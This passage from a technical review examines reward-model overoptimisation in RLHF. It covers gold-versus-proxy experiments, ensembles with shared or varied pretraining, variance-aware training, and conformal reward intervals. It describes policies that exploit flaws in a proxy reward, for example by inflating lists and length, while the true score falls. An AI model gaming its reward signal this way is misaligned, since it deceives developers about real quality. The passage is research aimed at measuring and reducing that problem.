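1. Generate pairs of answers and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
2. Train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels.
3. Optimise a language model against a proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
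4. Track the gold score of the answers as optimisation proceeds.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because under the formula above the true reward always increases with the score. Some errors must be larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring answers.

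Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by the KL divergence from its original behaviour. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score followed

d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the rationality coefficient. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

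*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The gold model can score any answer, so an experimenter could compare an ensemble's disagreement with its error on every answer at every stage, but the best-known ensemble studies measured other things.

### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

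In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxy models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, differing only in the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

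They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three gave higher final gold scores than single proxies, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Of the three, only the average overoptimised, and only when the labels were noisy.

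In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalising variance across it reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and this larger penalty noticeably lowered its performance.

How much of this improvement came from using disagreement? The next table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the ensemble's answer to a single proxy's, with noisy labels:

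| Optimisation and proxy size | Average | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the gain came from averaging, which uses no uncertainty estimate. The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning.

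Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the average score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The larger increase suggests that disagreement rises on unfamiliar answers. The result with the penalty is harder to interpret, because training against disagreement favours any answer on which the members agree, including one they all overrate.

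The study measured final performance and average disagreement, but it did not report the coverage of any interval or whether the answers with the most disagreement had the largest errors. Loss on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict overoptimisation, since the proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three output layers on one shared network reached a gold score similar to that of three complete reward models, while using less compute. This result also measures performance rather than whether disagreement tracks error, and output layers on a shared network have even more opportunity to share errors than separate models do.

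### Changing the pretraining seed

Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining makes ensemble members too similar. To test this in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Their accuracies on held-out data were almost identical. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

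The differences appeared after selection. The researchers used one model to pick the best of 64 summaries and then scored the winner with the others:

| Model size | Score from the model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

For a single random summary, all three columns would be equal. At the largest size, the model that chose the summary scored it 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining did, but only 0.25 higher than models with the same pretraining. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore reveal less than half of this overrating, and less than a third at the two smaller sizes. These figures probably understate the shared error, because all 25 models learned from the same preference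 labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five and compared their best-of-n choices with ordinary answers from the language model. The next table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the ensemble's choice, for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Reward model | Summaries: average | Summaries: average minus standard deviation | Dialogue: average | Dialogue: average minus standard deviation |
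|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | – | 77.9% | – |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 89.5% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

Varying the pretraining seed worked better on both tasks. Subtracting the standard deviation never helped at this size, and on dialogue it made the result almost two points worse. With the smallest models, subtracting it helped slightly on summaries but not on dialogue. So most of the benefit again came from averaging, and there is little evidence that disagreement helped identify the overrated answers.

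All ensemble members shared some errors, even when their pretraining differed. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality, and became short and dropped numbers when models were trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The idle Seaquest policy exploited a similar weakness in Bayesian REX.

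The larger reward model that judged these results had learned from the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it was not a true gold model. An evaluator that shares the ensemble's mistakes hides them, and a separate language model, PaLM 2, revealed more overoptimisation in the policies it judged. Afrin and Shihab describe the opposite problem, in which independent noise in the evaluator cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the members, because it shifts every member's measured error by the same amount. They propose measuring the errors against two evaluators and using the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The noise cancels if the evaluators' own errors are independent, so a second evaluator trained on the same preferences would be a poor choice.

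### Variance-aware training

Later work has tried to make better use of disagreement. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten output layers on one frozen language model. The layers' scores for the same answer often differed widely, with a variance between 3 and 14. The score difference between two answers also varied across layers, so constant offsets between layers don't fully explain the disagreement.

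Their training method penalises changes in behaviour more heavily where the ten scores disagree. They prove that a simplified version of this rule is no more likely than an ordinary penalty to make the policy worse than the original. The proof assumes that the errors on different answers are independent and that the variance of each is known. A shared preference for lists violates the independence assumption, because it produces errors in the same direction on thousands of answers.

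In the main ensemble experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small language models with ordinary training and 80 with the variance-aware method, then scored them with a larger reward model. Ordinary training made 29% of the models worse than the original, compared with 5% for the variance-aware method. The average rewards, 0.31 and 0.34, were not significantly different.

This is good evidence of more stable training. But all the runs used the same ten output layers, so they differed only in training randomness and shared the same reward model errors, which are the errors the theorem concerns. The study measured only final performance, and the paper acknowledges that poorly calibrated variances could make the penalty too weak or too strong.

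Further experiments replaced the ensemble with a language model prompted to give a range of likely ratings. The variance-aware method again underperformed the original model less often, but the experiments defined the true reward as the midpoint of that same range. The reported uncertainty was therefore centred on the true reward by construction, which cannot be guaranteed for a real reward model.

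### Conformal intervals for rewards

Conformal prediction is a way to turn any model's scores into intervals with a stated coverage. It uses a calibration set, which consists of answers with known ratings that played no part in training. A simple version for 90% intervals works like this:

1. Set aside 999 rated answers.
2. For each one, calculate the absolute difference between the model's score and the rating.
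3. Sort the differences and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 1.3.
4. For a new answer, report the score ± 1.3.

The guarantee comes from the same rank argument as SBC. If the new answer is exchangeable with the 999, meaning that shuffling all 1,000 would not change their joint probability, its difference is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The difference therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 900 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model gets wide intervals.

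This version gives every answer an interval of the same width. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the width vary. Its reward model predicts quantiles of the rating, which divide the scale into K bins that should each contain the rating with probability 1/K. For each calibration answer, the method takes the narrowest block of m neighbouring bins, starting at m = 1 and increasing m until the block contains the actual rating. It then sorts the final values of m and picks one by the rule in step 3. A new answer's interval is its own narrowest block of that many bins.

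With 20 bins and accurate quantiles, a 90% interval needs about 18 bins. If the predicted quantiles are too close together, the interval will need more bins to cover 90% of the calibration answers. The proof also requires each larger block of bins to contain the smaller ones, which can fail if the ratings have several likely values that are far apart.

Optimisation breaks exchangeability because the answers produced in training have unusually high scores, while calibration answers come from an ordinary data set. In the example at the start of this section, calibrating on random answers would give intervals of about ± 1.64, with 90% coverage on further random answers but about 50% on the best of 64. Calibrating on best-of-64 answers would restore 90% coverage on them, but someone would have to rate them, and the answers keep changing during reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues list severe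 changes of this kind as a limitation.

Even on ordinary data, the guarantee holds only on average across answers, so coverage could be 95% for short answers and 60% for long ones. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual answer as the calibration set grows, but only if the predicted quantiles also become accurate. Because the intervals cover ratings, part of their width reflects differences between raters.

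Pan and colleagues tested whether the method's errors are smaller when its reported uncertainty is lower. On each of three data sets, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest reported uncertainty and measured the prediction error on those answers. On UltraFeedback, the method's mean squared error was 0.383, compared with 0.473 for an ensemble and 1.481 for a plain model on a randomly chosen half. The method also had the lowest error on the other two data sets.

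A method can score well on these figures either by making better predictions or by assigning higher confidence to its more accurate ones. Comparing each method's error on its confident half with its error on the whole test set would separate these two effects. The paper reports no coverage and no results from training a language model, although its abstract describes less reward hacking and better alignment.

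### Does better performance show that the uncertainty is calibrated?

A penalty on uncertainty can improve the final gold score even when the reported uncertainties are the wrong size, because tuning λ can compensate for their scale. With Coste and colleagues' rule, doubling every standard deviation and dividing λ by four leaves every penalised score, and therefore the trained policy, unchanged. At most one of these two sets of standard deviations can be calibrated, but a researcher who tunes λ for performance will find a good value for either. Hahami and colleagues similarly say that a freely chosen λ "may be absorbing miscalibration".

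Hahami and colleagues also derive that the penalty strength λ should be 1/(2β), where β is the weight on KL divergence, if the ensemble's spread is a correct Gaussian posterior. Coste and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main reinforcement-learning runs, which gives λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. The comparison is not conclusive, because Hahami and colleagues set the caution about rewards equal to the caution about changing the policy only for simplicity. But it does show that a penalty can work well at a strength far from the one Hahami and colleagues derived.

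A penalty can also help just by slowing optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. If the gold score would otherwise peak and then fall, anything that slows optimisation can improve the final result, even a penalty unrelated to the reward model's errors. In best-of-n sampling, a penalty can weaken selection for high average scores, much as choosing from fewer answers would.

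Pan and colleagues' proposed training rule shows how a mistake in interval width could pass unnoticed. The rule gives less weight to answers with wide intervals, and it estimates the noise in each score by dividing the interval's full width by 1.64. For a Gaussian, it should divide the half-width, so the estimated noise variance is four times too large. The rule subtracts this estimate from the total variance of the scores to get the variance of the real differences between answers. An answer's weight is the variance of the real differences divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Suppose the real differences have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1 for every answer, so the total is 5. The correct weight is 4/5, but the rule estimates 4 for the noise and 1 for the differences, which gives 1/5. Training would be more cautious than intended, and the final score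 might well improve.

Caution is unlikely to explain every result. Coste and colleagues' ensembles outperformed a single proxy with a strong KL penalty, and Banerjee and colleagues adjusted their KL weights so that both methods moved the model about equally far from the original. Matching the distance is a useful control, but it doesn't show that the penalty fell on the answers that were scored wrongly. A stricter control would shuffle the disagreement values among answers with similar average scores and repeat the training. If the shuffled penalty worked just as well, the improvement would not depend on which answers the members disagreed about.

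The gold-reward design also allows a direct test without human labels. The experimenter would save two answers to each of 1,000 prompts at the start of optimisation, at the peak of the gold score and at the end. At each stage, they would compare the ensemble's predicted difference in reward between the two answers with the gold difference, and report the coverage of the 90% intervals and the rank correlation between disagreement and error. Using differences removes the offsets. To put the ensemble and gold rewards on the same scale, the gold model should label the training pairs at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. If it always picks the higher-scoring answer, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels don't show how large the differences are. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the coverage would be about one percentage point.
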